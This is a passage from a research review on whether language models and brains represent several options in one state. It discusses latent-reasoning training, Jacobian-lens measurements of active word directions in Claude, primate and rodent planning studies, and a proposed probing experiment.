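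However, low entropy in the final output doesn't show that earlier layers lost the alternatives. A network might compare two options in its middle layers and then output the winner with high confidence. The random network is also a weak comparison, since an untrained model has no basis for a confident prediction. The experiment shows that pretraining makes the final output concentrate on one option, but not how many options earlier layers can keep separate.

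### Training a model to hold several chains

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that the collapse is a fault of particular methods, and they train models to produce better mixtures. Their method, Latent-SFT, divides a written solution into segments of two or four tokens and compresses each segment into a weighted average of token vectors. It trains these averages so that the model can reconstruct the rest of the solution from them. The model then learns to generate the averages itself, and Latent-SFT adds random noise to the targets so that the model doesn't memorise them.

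The method works well as a form of compression. On four sets of arithmetic problems, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8%, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning and 27.6% for Coconut. It used about 10 latent thoughts, while written reasoning used 57 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved on harder problems, from 73.8% to 79.8% on one set and from 17.7% to 19.2% on another. On the second set, the written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, so the limit probably cut many of them short.

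To check for several paths, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each arithmetic problem. They measured how much probability the latent thoughts gave to the tokens of each solution, converted the results into shares $P_m$ that add up to 1, and calculated an effective number of paths:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_m P_m \ln P_m\right).$$

The measure is 1 if one solution has all the support and 4 if four solutions share it equally. It averaged between three and four, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence that the model follows several chains in parallel.

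But shares don't measure total support, so a model that supports none of the solutions can appear to follow all of them.

The alternative solutions also overlap. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. Another computes 3 + 4 = 7 and then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. A thought that gives high probability to "16" or "3" can fit either solution, depending on how the solution's tokens line up with the thoughts. Deng and colleagues' own measurements also confirm that each thought compresses several tokens of one solution, so two high-probability tokens may be successive parts of a single path.

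The results therefore show, at most, that latent thoughts contain parts of several solutions. Accuracy could improve because the model uses them in parallel or because it compresses one solution better. Separating these explanations would require weakening the tokens that belong to only one solution and checking whether the model switches to another.

Training a model on more valid solutions doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make its latent thoughts carry several reasoning paths. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from additional correct solutions to the same problems. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a model's latent thoughts to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons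 in writing. A teacher that follows one solution at a time does little to train the model to hold two at once.

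## How many concepts does a language model hold during an ordinary forward pass?

Soft tokens and latent thoughts change a model's input. In ordinary use, a language model reads plain text and predicts each next token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied which words a model is ready to express during such a pass, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle layers, a typical residual stream vector contained about 25 active word directions but far fewer separate ideas.

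### A lens for unspoken words

Because the logit lens reads every hidden state through the output layer, it assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer. This becomes less accurate further from the output. The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and later ones. To a first approximation, the shift is the original change multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

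$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying the output layer's weights by $J_\ell$ gives every token $w$ in the vocabulary its own direction $v_w$ at layer $\ell$. The inner product $v_w \cdot h$ then estimates how strongly the hidden state $h$ inclines the model to output $w$, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output a token from the vector's effect in one particular text.

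Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple case in which the model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed to "6", so the model used the "spider" component to reach its original answer.

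Independent work on open models supports some of these findings. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B with a similar prompt. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt, and the article didn't measure how many words were active at once. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses.

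### Counting the active words

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so many different sums of word directions can reproduce the same hidden state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues look for a sum with few terms and no negative strengths. They compare the improvement from each added word direction with the improvement from a control set of random directions of the same size. The occupancy is the count at which word directions stop doing better than random ones.

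The control matters because a large set of directions always contains a few good matches by luck. If the vector has 4,096 dimensions and the control set has 100,000 random directions, the best of them would explain about half a percent of the vector's variance by chance, and 25 chosen this way would explain more than a tenth. Occupancy is therefore the number of word directions that exceed this chance level, which may be fewer than the number present because weaker concepts go uncounted.

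The researchers number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. Occupancy was near zero in the first third and had a median of about 25 from roughly layer 38 to layer 92, although it varied with the text. In the middle layers the researchers measured, these words never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the random control explained. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the words take up 10% of the dimensions or carry 10% of the information.

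A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part built from 16 word directions, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the chosen item for another along the first part, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap along the remainder.

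The median of 25 is how many word directions were active in the texts the researchers sampled, not the maximum possible. The theoretical figure of 35 is an estimate of how many features could be active before interference made them unreadable.

Anthropic says in its summary that the model holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time", but the figure of 25 words is not a count of concepts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue that many of the words are redundant, because several may describe one object or scene. They suggest that the 25 words may amount to a single "state of mind". For comparison, they put human working memory at three or four items.

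The count can also be too low, because it may miss concepts that have no token of their own. In the collected commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long note that the vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog". Separate tokens for the same concept have the opposite effect and inflate the count.

### Eighty words or one category?

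To separate words from ideas, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens. They made one count across all the middle layers, where a word had to reach the top 25 in at least one layer, and another at layer 79 alone.

| List | Layers searched | List words present at a comma |
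|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | All middle layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated words | Layer 79 only | 1 or 2 |
| Words from one category | All middle layers | Nearly all 80 |

With unrelated words, the count stayed at about six however long the list became, and only the most recent few words remained. Different layers can represent different words, so the count for one activation vector, which comes from a single layer, is only one or two.

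The researchers interpret the bottom row as a single category, although it looks like an enormous memory. After the first few items, the readout contained nearly the whole category, including words the model hadn't read yet, so it can't be a record of the list. After the single word "shark", it contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When a list of eight animals continued with colours, one colour displaced most of the animals. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the new category cleared them, not the passage of time.

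A list word counts as present in a layer only if it is in that layer's top 25, so at most 25 can count as present in one vector. The researchers reached nearly 80 only by pooling many layers.

A simplified code shows how one active category can produce so many words. Let each animal's direction combine a part $c$ that all animals share with a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$v_i = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,u_i,$$

where $c$ and all the $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the hidden state is just $c$, every animal word has a readout of 0.6, while a word unrelated to animals has a readout of 0. All 80 animals then rank above the unrelated words, although the vector contains no particular animal. If the state instead holds two animals, $v_1 + v_2$, their readouts are 1.36 and those of the other 78 are still 0.72.

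Even sparse decomposition can split one idea into many words. If the vocabulary has no word for the shared part $c$, the best single animal direction explains 36% of $c$, five together explain 74%, and 25 explain 93%, because the parts specific to each animal average out as more directions are combined. This supports Dehaene and Naccache's suspicion that 25 active word directions needn't mean 25 separate contents.

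The vector at a comma has little need to hold earlier words from the list, because attention can retrieve them from their own positions, as in the tests of listed pairs. The model also had no instruction to remember them. The small number for unrelated words, one or two, is therefore not evidence that the model forgets the rest of the list. It measures how many the model represented at one layer in this task, and a task that required more might produce a higher number.

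The category effect makes it hard to count options, because rival options usually belong to the same category. If a model is choosing a sport, "soccer", "rugby" and "tennis" may all appear because it is comparing three sports or because it is representing sport in general. In the experiment where the model silently chose an item and then named it, the order of ten candidates in the lens correlated strongly with the order of their output scores, and the correlation grew towards the end of the middle layers. Each word's strength may act as an evaluation of that candidate, but the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so some correlation is expected even if the model never compared the candidates.

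Several related words can also represent uncertainty about one value. When the researchers asked the model to count the characters in each line of a text, the readout after a 40-character line contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These numbers could be competing estimates of the line's length, or they could appear because similar numbers have overlapping directions.

### Half of one country, half of another

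The word lists show what accumulates as a model reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested what happens when two concepts enter at exactly the same position. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the states for pure B and pure A:

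$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha) - h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1) - h(0)\big)}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}.$$

The value $s$ is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and it doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly as the share of A increased. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold.

An average over many sentences could look misleadingly graded or sharp, so the researchers also examined individual trials at the most ambiguous mixture. In early layers, most trials had an $s$ near 0.5. In the middle layers, the values clustered near 0 and 1, so the same mixture became A in some sentences and B in others. The part of the vector made of word directions split this way earlier than the rest did.

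The change happens across many layers. The range of $\alpha$ over which $s$ moves from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42. This resembles the Hopfield network given an equal mixture of two patterns, where a slight bias grows until the network settles on one of them.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind. In their theory of the brain, the global neuronal workspace, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared system of limited capacity, and it enters all at once or not at all. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that the researchers had not shown this all-or-none entry. After the researchers added the new analyses, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledged the quick transition to one possibility, but they still write that all-or-none entry "remains to be fully demonstrated".

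The experiment shows that a model can receive two concepts in one vector and keep mostly one of them. This agrees with the collapse of equally weighted soft tokens in QwQ-32B, and the change happens well before the final layers. But a value of $s$ near 0 doesn't prove that A has vanished, because a later layer could still detect A if 3% of the difference between the two states remained and the noise in that direction were small enough.

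The input is also unusual, because ordinary text never contains a token that is half France and half China. A reader who sees a smudged word normally decides which word it is, which is a different task from comparing two countries as holiday destinations.

### Holding a thought while calculating

A model can keep two concepts active when instructed to concentrate on both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. They applied the lens to the tokens of the copied sentence. Citrus and farm-animal words alternated in the ranking at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", but neither kind appeared at "on".

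To test whether the concepts competed, the researchers looked at tokens where one of them was in the lens's top ten and measured how often the other was too. Both were present at 46% of these tokens, compared with 53% in a control that measured the second concept in a separate prompt, where the model had only that task. The concepts therefore appeared together almost as often as they would if they were independent.

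By contrast, when the instruction combined citrus fruits with working out $3^2 - 2$, the concept and the calculated answer shared only 9% of such tokens, compared with 29% in the control. In the example shown, citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". The dual task also reduced the share of trials in which the answer reached the top five anywhere in the copied sentence, from 95% to 72%. Dehaene and Naccache describe this drop as moderate and say it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

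Part of the exclusion could come from using ranks. A calculation brings in several words, such as "nine", "seven", "equals" and "answer", which could push "orange" from tenth place to fifteenth without making it any weaker. But two lists of fruits and animals also compete for ten places and show almost no exclusion, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Measuring strengths as well as ranks would help settle it.

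The instruction may also matter less than it seems. In separate tests of single concepts and calculations, the target appeared in the readout on most trials when the prompt just mentioned it, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that rate only modestly. Two concepts that appear together may therefore be recently mentioned topics that the model is not using.

Search is closer to the arithmetic condition, because a network has to keep one option available while it evaluates another. The result suggests that this is harder than holding two concepts passively, though the test used only one kind of calculation, which had nothing to do with fruit. A model might do better if the two were part of the same problem.

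### Several tasks from one prompt

An older finding seems to conflict with this picture. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong and colleagues gave language models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. If half the examples turn a country into its capital, half write the country's name in uppercase, and the prompt ends with "Japan", a model can give substantial probability to both "Tokyo" and "JAPAN" in one forward pass. Xiong and colleagues found this behaviour in several families of models. Larger models could handle more tasks at once, and their probabilities reflected the mix of examples better. The behaviour also emerged in models trained on only one task at a time.

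The final hidden state therefore meets the permissive standard for holding several options, as it does for any uncertain prediction. This doesn't show that the model compared the answers, since the probabilities can reflect how many examples of each task the prompt contains. Once the model has written the first token of one answer, it normally continues with that answer.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments differ from the later ones by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mainly in what was ambiguous. In the later mixed-country test, the identity of a word was unclear, and settling on one reading usually helps a model understand the rest of the sentence. In Xiong and colleagues' prompts, the input was clear but the desired output was not. Next-token prediction training rewards a model for spreading its probability when several continuations are plausible, which favors preserving that kind of ambiguity.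 The tasks also differ in difficulty, since finding a capital may take a single lookup, while computing $3^2 - 2$ requires an intermediate result. The collapse of one mixture in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that every mixture collapses there.

### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens assigns one direction to each token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". The researchers tried to overcome this with the oracle lens, an extension that describes a hidden state as a sum of short phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance. This figure was calculated after a rescaling, which makes it hard to compare with the 10% for single words. The result still suggests that some of what the standard lens misses could be put into words.

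Butlin and his co-authors warn that such omissions could lead researchers to underestimate how much the model holds. The near-zero occupancy in the first third of the layers is similarly ambiguous. Those layers may contain nothing the model could report, or they may represent reportable content in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't translate.

Much of what the lens doesn't capture probably isn't an option. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the word directions with features from sparse autoencoders, at most about 15% of the features were closely aligned with a few words, not counting those that merely trigger the next token. The others were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But they could also include evaluations, because a network can use a number that measures how good a move is without ever being ready to output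 it.

The lens also returns an unstructured list, so it can't show binding. In the researchers' example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three belong together. Similarly, a list of options and evaluations wouldn't show which evaluation belongs to which option.

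## Are the options present together or one after another?

In the tests with lists of unrelated words, researchers found more words when they counted across all of Claude's middle layers than when they counted in one layer. Pooling measurements can make options that appear separately seem to be present together. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they averaged brain activity over many trials, which led to a dispute about whether monkeys plan two movements at once.

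### How averaging turns one option into two

Suppose a monkey sees one target on the left and one on the right, and learns only later which one to reach for. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for neurons that prefer each direction.

| What the monkey plans | Left-preferring neurons | Right-preferring neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A left reach | 20 | 4 |
| A right reach | 4 | 20 |
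| One reach per trial, left on half the trials (average) | 12 | 12 |
| Both reaches on every trial | 12 | 12 |

If neurons that prefer up or down fire at 8 spikes per second, both groups look active in the last two rows. The averages are identical, although no trial in the third row contains both plans.

Averaging across trials can also make activity look as if it encodes the options' values. If the monkey plans the left reach on 75% of trials, the average rates are 16 and 8. The state is $a$ on those trials and $b$ on the rest, so the mean is $0.75a + 0.25b$. An amplitude code would produce the same pattern for two options with different values, but here the weights only reflect how often the monkey planned each reach.

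Single trials can show whether the options are present together or one after another, but one neuron is too noisy for this. In a quarter of a second, a neuron firing at 20, 12 or 4 spikes per second produces on average 5, 3 or 1 spikes, and a count of 3 is plausible at any of these rates. Sixty similar neurons together produce about 300, 180 or 60 spikes. If they vary independently, with the usual randomness of spike counts, the standard deviations are about 17, 13 and 8, small enough to tell the three rates apart. Recording many neurons at once can therefore replace averaging over many trials.

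### One reach plan or two?

Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, recorded neurons in a region that helps plan arm movements. Two possible targets appeared, and a later cue identified the correct one without showing its location. Of the task-related neurons with a preferred direction, 43% fired when either target was near that direction. Together, the neurons produced two sustained signals, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other weakened. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the brain first specifies several reaches and then eliminates all but one.

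*Motor planning under uncertainty* (2021) points out that the studies that appeared to find signals for two targets at once used single electrodes, which record only a few cells at a time. These studies combined data from many trials, so the apparent double signal could come from planning a movement to one target on some trials and to the other on the rest.

Cisek and Kalaska had tried to rule out the possibility that the monkey plans for only one target on each trial. For each neuron, they took the median activity on trials with targets at right angles to its preferred direction. They then calculated how often the neuron's activity exceeded that median on trials with a target in its preferred direction or directly opposite. Activity should exceed the median on about half of these trials if the monkey plans for one of the two targets at random, and more often if both plans are present on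 every trial.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found a weakness in this control. When they simulated a monkey that plans only one reach per trial, and nearly always the same one, the control wrongly indicated two plans.

The way the analysis selects neurons probably explains this. If the monkey always plans the right reach, right-preferring neurons are active on nearly all left–right trials and left-preferring neurons on almost none. The average over both groups should still be about 50%. But when Dekleva and colleagues repeated the analysis, they kept only neurons that respond most to target pairs along their preferred direction. This rule excludes a left-preferring neuron that fires at 4 spikes per second on left–right trials and 8 on up–down trials, so the analysis drops the neurons that would have shown that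 the left plan was missing.

### Decoding individual trials

Dekleva and colleagues trained two monkeys to move a cursor to one of two opposite targets. The targets stayed on the screen for 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, then disappeared for 250 to 500 milliseconds before a cue showed which one was correct. On some trials, the monkeys had to choose without a cue. The researchers recorded 108 to 154 neurons at a time and reduced their activity to a vector of ten numbers.

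The researchers used trials with only one target to find where this vector clustered when the monkey planned each direction. For two-target trials, they measured how close the vector was to the clusters for the two available reaches. They combined the two distances into an index from 0, for a single plan, to 1, for both plans. They also simulated two ways neurons might represent both reaches, to check that the index would detect them.

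| Neural states with an index above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One-target trials | 3% | 1% |
| Two-target trials | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated states with both plans | 84% | 87% |

In Dekleva and colleagues' data, neural activity in two-target trials looked almost exactly like activity in one-target trials. When they averaged the data as earlier studies had done, signals for both targets reappeared. The monkeys planned a movement to their preferred target about 75% of the time, so averaging would combine trials with different plans and produce both signals.

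On trials without a cue, the first decoded plan usually predicted which target the monkey chose. When a cue appeared, the monkeys reacted faster if they had a strong plan for the correct target. When they reached for the wrong target, they followed their initial plan over 90% of the time, either because they never changed it or because they returned to it after the cue.

The experiment also gives some evidence against rapid switching between plans. The researchers smoothed the firing rates with a filter 150 milliseconds wide. If the two plans had alternated every 125 milliseconds, this filter would have blurred them into intermediate states, and the index would probably have been high.

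The premotor cortex may still be able to represent two plans at once. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy, with no need to memorise the targets and little time pressure, so the monkeys may have used a simpler strategy than monkeys in earlier studies. The index is also based on the assumption that a state with two plans lies near both single-plan clusters. If the brain represents a pair of options in directions that it doesn't use for either option alone, the state could be far from both clusters, and the index might miss it.

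### Later evidence for two plans

Suriya-Arunroj and Gail (2019), in *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process*, used a task that discouraged early commitment. Two arrowheads indicated opposite reaches, and their sizes showed how likely each reach was to be correct. The odds ranged from certainty in one direction to certainty in the other, including equal odds. A later cue usually specified the reach, and free-choice trials were rare.

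The researchers recorded 561 neurons in the premotor cortex and 517 in a parietal region that also plans reaches. Roughly half of the neurons in each region were selective for the planned goal, and most of these fell into two groups, which the researchers call down-regulating and up-regulating. Down-regulating neurons were active for both goals at equal odds and became less active as the odds shifted towards the goal opposite their preferred one. Up-regulating neurons became more active only as the odds shifted towards their preferred goal.

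Random guessing doesn't explain this pattern well. Suppose neurons in both groups fire at 20 spikes per second when their preferred goal is certain and at 4 when the opposite goal is certain. If the monkey planned one goal at random when the odds were equal, both groups should average 12. Instead, the down-regulating neurons seem to have stayed near their upper level and the up-regulating ones near their lower level.

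A strong preference for one goal could also produce this result. If the monkey always planned the left reach at equal odds, left-preferring neurons would stay near 20 and right-preferring neurons near 4. The two groups are therefore good evidence that both goals are present at once only if they don't correspond to the goals the monkey favoured and neglected. The gradual change with the odds is weaker evidence, because the averages would also change gradually if the monkey planned the likelier goal more often.

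Some experiments on people also favour parallel planning. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* (2015), participants prepared to reach quickly for one of two possible targets. One target allowed them to turn the wrist either way, while the other required a particular direction. When reaching for the flexible target, they tended to turn the wrist in the direction the other target required. They also started and finished the movement sooner when the two reaches required compatible wrist positions.

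Oostwoud Wijdenes, Ivry and Bays (2016), in *Competition between movement plans increases motor variability*, found that movements were more variable when people prepared two at once. They attribute this to the plans sharing a neural resource limited by noise, which resembles interference between options in one vector. But movements might also have been more variable because the brain alternated between the plans and spent less time on each.

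Behaviour alone can't easily settle the question. People forced to move before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them. They could be averaging two plans or following a single plan that makes later correction easy. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* (2021) objects that the single-plan explanation doesn't specify how the brain computes such a plan. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that two complete plans were present at the same moment.

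### Brains that alternate between options

In other regions, there is direct evidence that options are represented one after another. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) tracked neural activity while monkeys made individual choices. The activity alternated between states associated with the values of the two available options, and the timing of these states predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

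This matters for the earlier finding that monkeys' brains have distinct directions for the values of left and right offers, because that study included the orbitofrontal cortex. Distinct directions would let one population hold both values at once, but they would be just as useful for labelling the values if the population alternated between them.

*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports much faster alternation, recorded in rats running through a maze that split into a left and a right arm. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular location, but they can also fire for locations ahead of it. Activity for the arm the rat did not go on to choose therefore had to represent a possible path rather than its actual one.

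Some cells for the left and right arms of the maze fired in strict alternation, switching with each cycle of the theta rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats about eight times per second. Each arm was therefore represented for about 125 milliseconds at a time. Kay and colleagues found this pattern in 8–9% of their samples of cell pairs. In a related pattern, individual cells tended to skip every other cycle, and this tendency was stronger as the rats approached the junction than after they had passed it.

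To check whether whole populations of neurons alternated, the researchers decoded the rat's represented location from all the relevant electrodes together. They looked for periods when the decoded location switched between left and right over at least four successive cycles. These periods were more common than expected from 10,000 random reorderings of the cycles ($P = 0.0034$). Of the 141 periods, 93 were also individually unlikely to be due to chance.

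Within a cycle, activity for the alternative arm occurred mainly in the second half, when activity for locations ahead of the rat also tends to occur. An average over one second would include about four turns for each arm, so it would not show this order.

Reviews may describe such findings differently because they use different timescales. *Thinking about possibilities* (2022) refers to simultaneous representations of the left and right paths. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) describes future paths in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex as separated in time by alternating theta cycles. Both descriptions can be accurate if "simultaneous" means within the same second, but only the one in *Skipping ahead* applies to the neural state at one moment.

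The decoded alternation did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn. Kay and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that the hippocampus represents several possible futures, but not that the rat compares them through this alternation.

In principle, a system can compare two options without holding both at once in the alternating population. Suppose the left option is worth 0.9 and the right one 0.4. A second population could add the current value whenever the left option is active and subtract it whenever the right one is. Its total would rise by 0.5 with each full cycle, which favours the left option. The second population would need to store only this running total, so no vector would have to contain both options.

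### Layers and positions instead of time

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers studying a transformer don't need repeated trials to remove noise, because a model with fixed weights and settings produces essentially the same activation vector every time it receives the same input. But if they pool different inputs, options can still seem to be present together when they aren't. If one probe detects option A in the vectors for half of the inputs and another detects option B in half, the same vector may contain both options for as many as half of the inputs, or for none. Researchers can tell how often the options occur together only by comparing the two probes' results on each input.

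Options can also occupy different layers. Suppose a model evaluates option A in layers 20 to 24, removes it from the residual stream, and then evaluates option B in layers 25 to 29. Counting over all ten layers gives two options, but no single layer contains both. To remove A, a later layer has to write the negative of A's vector into the stream.

This kind of serial search needs more layers as the number of options grows. If a model needs three layers to generate, evaluate and compare each option, seven options take 21 layers in series but could take only three in parallel. A model can also search serially by writing out options one at a time as text, which gives it a new forward pass for every token.

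Two options at separate token positions are present at the same time, but not in the same vector. An experiment that changes the activations at all positions can show that the model uses both options without showing that any one vector holds them both.

To test whether one vector holds several options at once, researchers have to control which paths information can take. They can choose one vector, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and block attention so that information about the options reaches later tokens only through that vector. They must also block position $t$'s access to the option descriptions after layer $\ell$, because otherwise later layers could retrieve an option that was missing from the vector.

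Such blocking may disrupt the model for other reasons, so a useful control is to repeat it with only one option in the prompt. If the model can no longer answer a question about that option, its failure with several options is not evidence about how many options one vector can hold.

### Building a test with known scores

A direct test needs options whose scores the researcher knows but the prompt doesn't state. For example, a prompt could describe several delivery routes, each with two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A rule at the start specifies whether $y$ is a bonus or a penalty, so the score is

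$$s = x + r y,$$

where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Names, numbers and the order of the routes should vary independently between prompts. Otherwise, the name of a route or its place in the list could reveal its score.

The question should come after position $t$ and ask for either the best route or the worst. The chosen vector then can't contain the final answer, because the model hasn't processed the question yet. This makes the test demanding, since a model might normally score the routes only after processing the question. If the vector contains no scores, researchers can repeat the test with the question first, but they would need another way to distinguish scores from a prepared answer.

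The prompt should also list some routes as closed. If these are as easy to decode as the open ones, the vector may contain a copy of the list instead of a set of candidates. A second control uses the same list with a task that doesn't involve choosing, such as counting the routes. Options that are represented just as strongly during this task are probably there because the model read them, not because it is comparing them.

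### Decoding every option from the same vector

The researchers first measure whether probes can recover all the open routes and their scores from one vector. They train the probes on some prompts and test them on others with new combinations of routes and scores. They should count an input as a success only if the probes recover every route and score correctly.

A probe may compute a score that the model never computed. The rule for bonuses and penalties helps detect this. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent, with zero mean and equal variance, and $r$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the vector contains only $x$, $y$ and $r$ as separate linear features, the best linear probe can recover $x$ but not the product $ry$, so it explains at most half of the variance in the scores. A linear probe can do better only if the vector already contains the product or something related to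 it.

The product might still arise by accident, because any large nonlinear network mixes its inputs in many ways. Researchers should train the same probes on an untrained copy of the network and on earlier layers of the trained one. They should also train probes to predict scores assigned at random to the routes in the training prompts. If these probes perform as well as the original ones, successful decoding is not evidence that the model evaluated the routes.

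### Removing options and exchanging scores

The next step is to change one option in the vector and observe the choice. With three routes worth 9, 6 and 2, the expected answers are:

| Change to the vector | Best route | Worst route |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | C |
| Remove A | B | C |
| Remove B | A | C |
| Remove C | A | B |
| Exchange the scores of A and B | B | C |
| Exchange the scores of B and C | A | B |
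| Exchange the scores of A and C | C | A |

After removing A, the researchers should decode B and C again. Both options' identities and scores should still be recoverable, although the raw readouts may shift slightly because A no longer interferes with them. In the four-dimensional example, removing A would lower B's readout from 1.1 to the correct value of 1. As controls, the researchers should separately remove a random vector of the same length and the direction of a route that isn't in the prompt, neither of which should change the choice.

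Swapping the scores of two options tests binding more directly, because the vector still contains the same options and scores. A plain sum of options and scores leaves nothing to swap, since it doesn't record which score belongs to which option. If the vector uses an amplitude code, where each option's strength represents its score, swapping the scores means swapping the two options' strengths.

An intervention could also change the answer just by making the model more likely to say "B". Asking for both the best and the worst route controls for this. When A and B exchange scores, the model's answer for the best route should change to B, but its answer for the worst should remain C. Making "B" more likely in general would affect both answers. Exchanging two equal scores is another control, because a clean intervention should leave the vector and both answers unchanged.

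The vector might contain pointers to the descriptions instead of the options themselves, like the pointer that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for "pie". To test this, researchers can copy the vector into a prompt that contains no routes and ask the question. If the model still answers correctly and responds to the same edits, the vector alone contained enough information. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the vector in the usual way in the new prompt.

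### Raising the number of options

Finally, the researchers can increase the number of routes from one and plot failures separately for decoding, removal and score exchange, since each may start to fail at a different number of routes. For example, decoding might work for ten routes, while exchanging scores changes the choice correctly for only three.

Different ways of storing the options should produce different curves. If the vector holds one randomly selected route, probes will recover each of $k$ routes on only $1/k$ of inputs. If it has four slots, the number of recoverable routes should stop rising at four. Interference between overlapping directions should cause a more gradual decline, with probes failing first on routes that have similar directions.

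The joint success rate declines somewhat as routes are added, even without interference, because each extra route is another chance for an error. The researchers should therefore compare the joint success rate for $k$ routes with the single-route rate raised to the power $k$.

Adding routes also lengthens the prompt and usually makes the choice harder, because the best two scores tend to be closer together. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two averages 0.33 for two routes but only 0.125 for seven. An experiment can keep the prompt length fixed by replacing closed routes with open ones, but it has to control the gap separately. Otherwise, a close decision could look like a lack of room in the vector.
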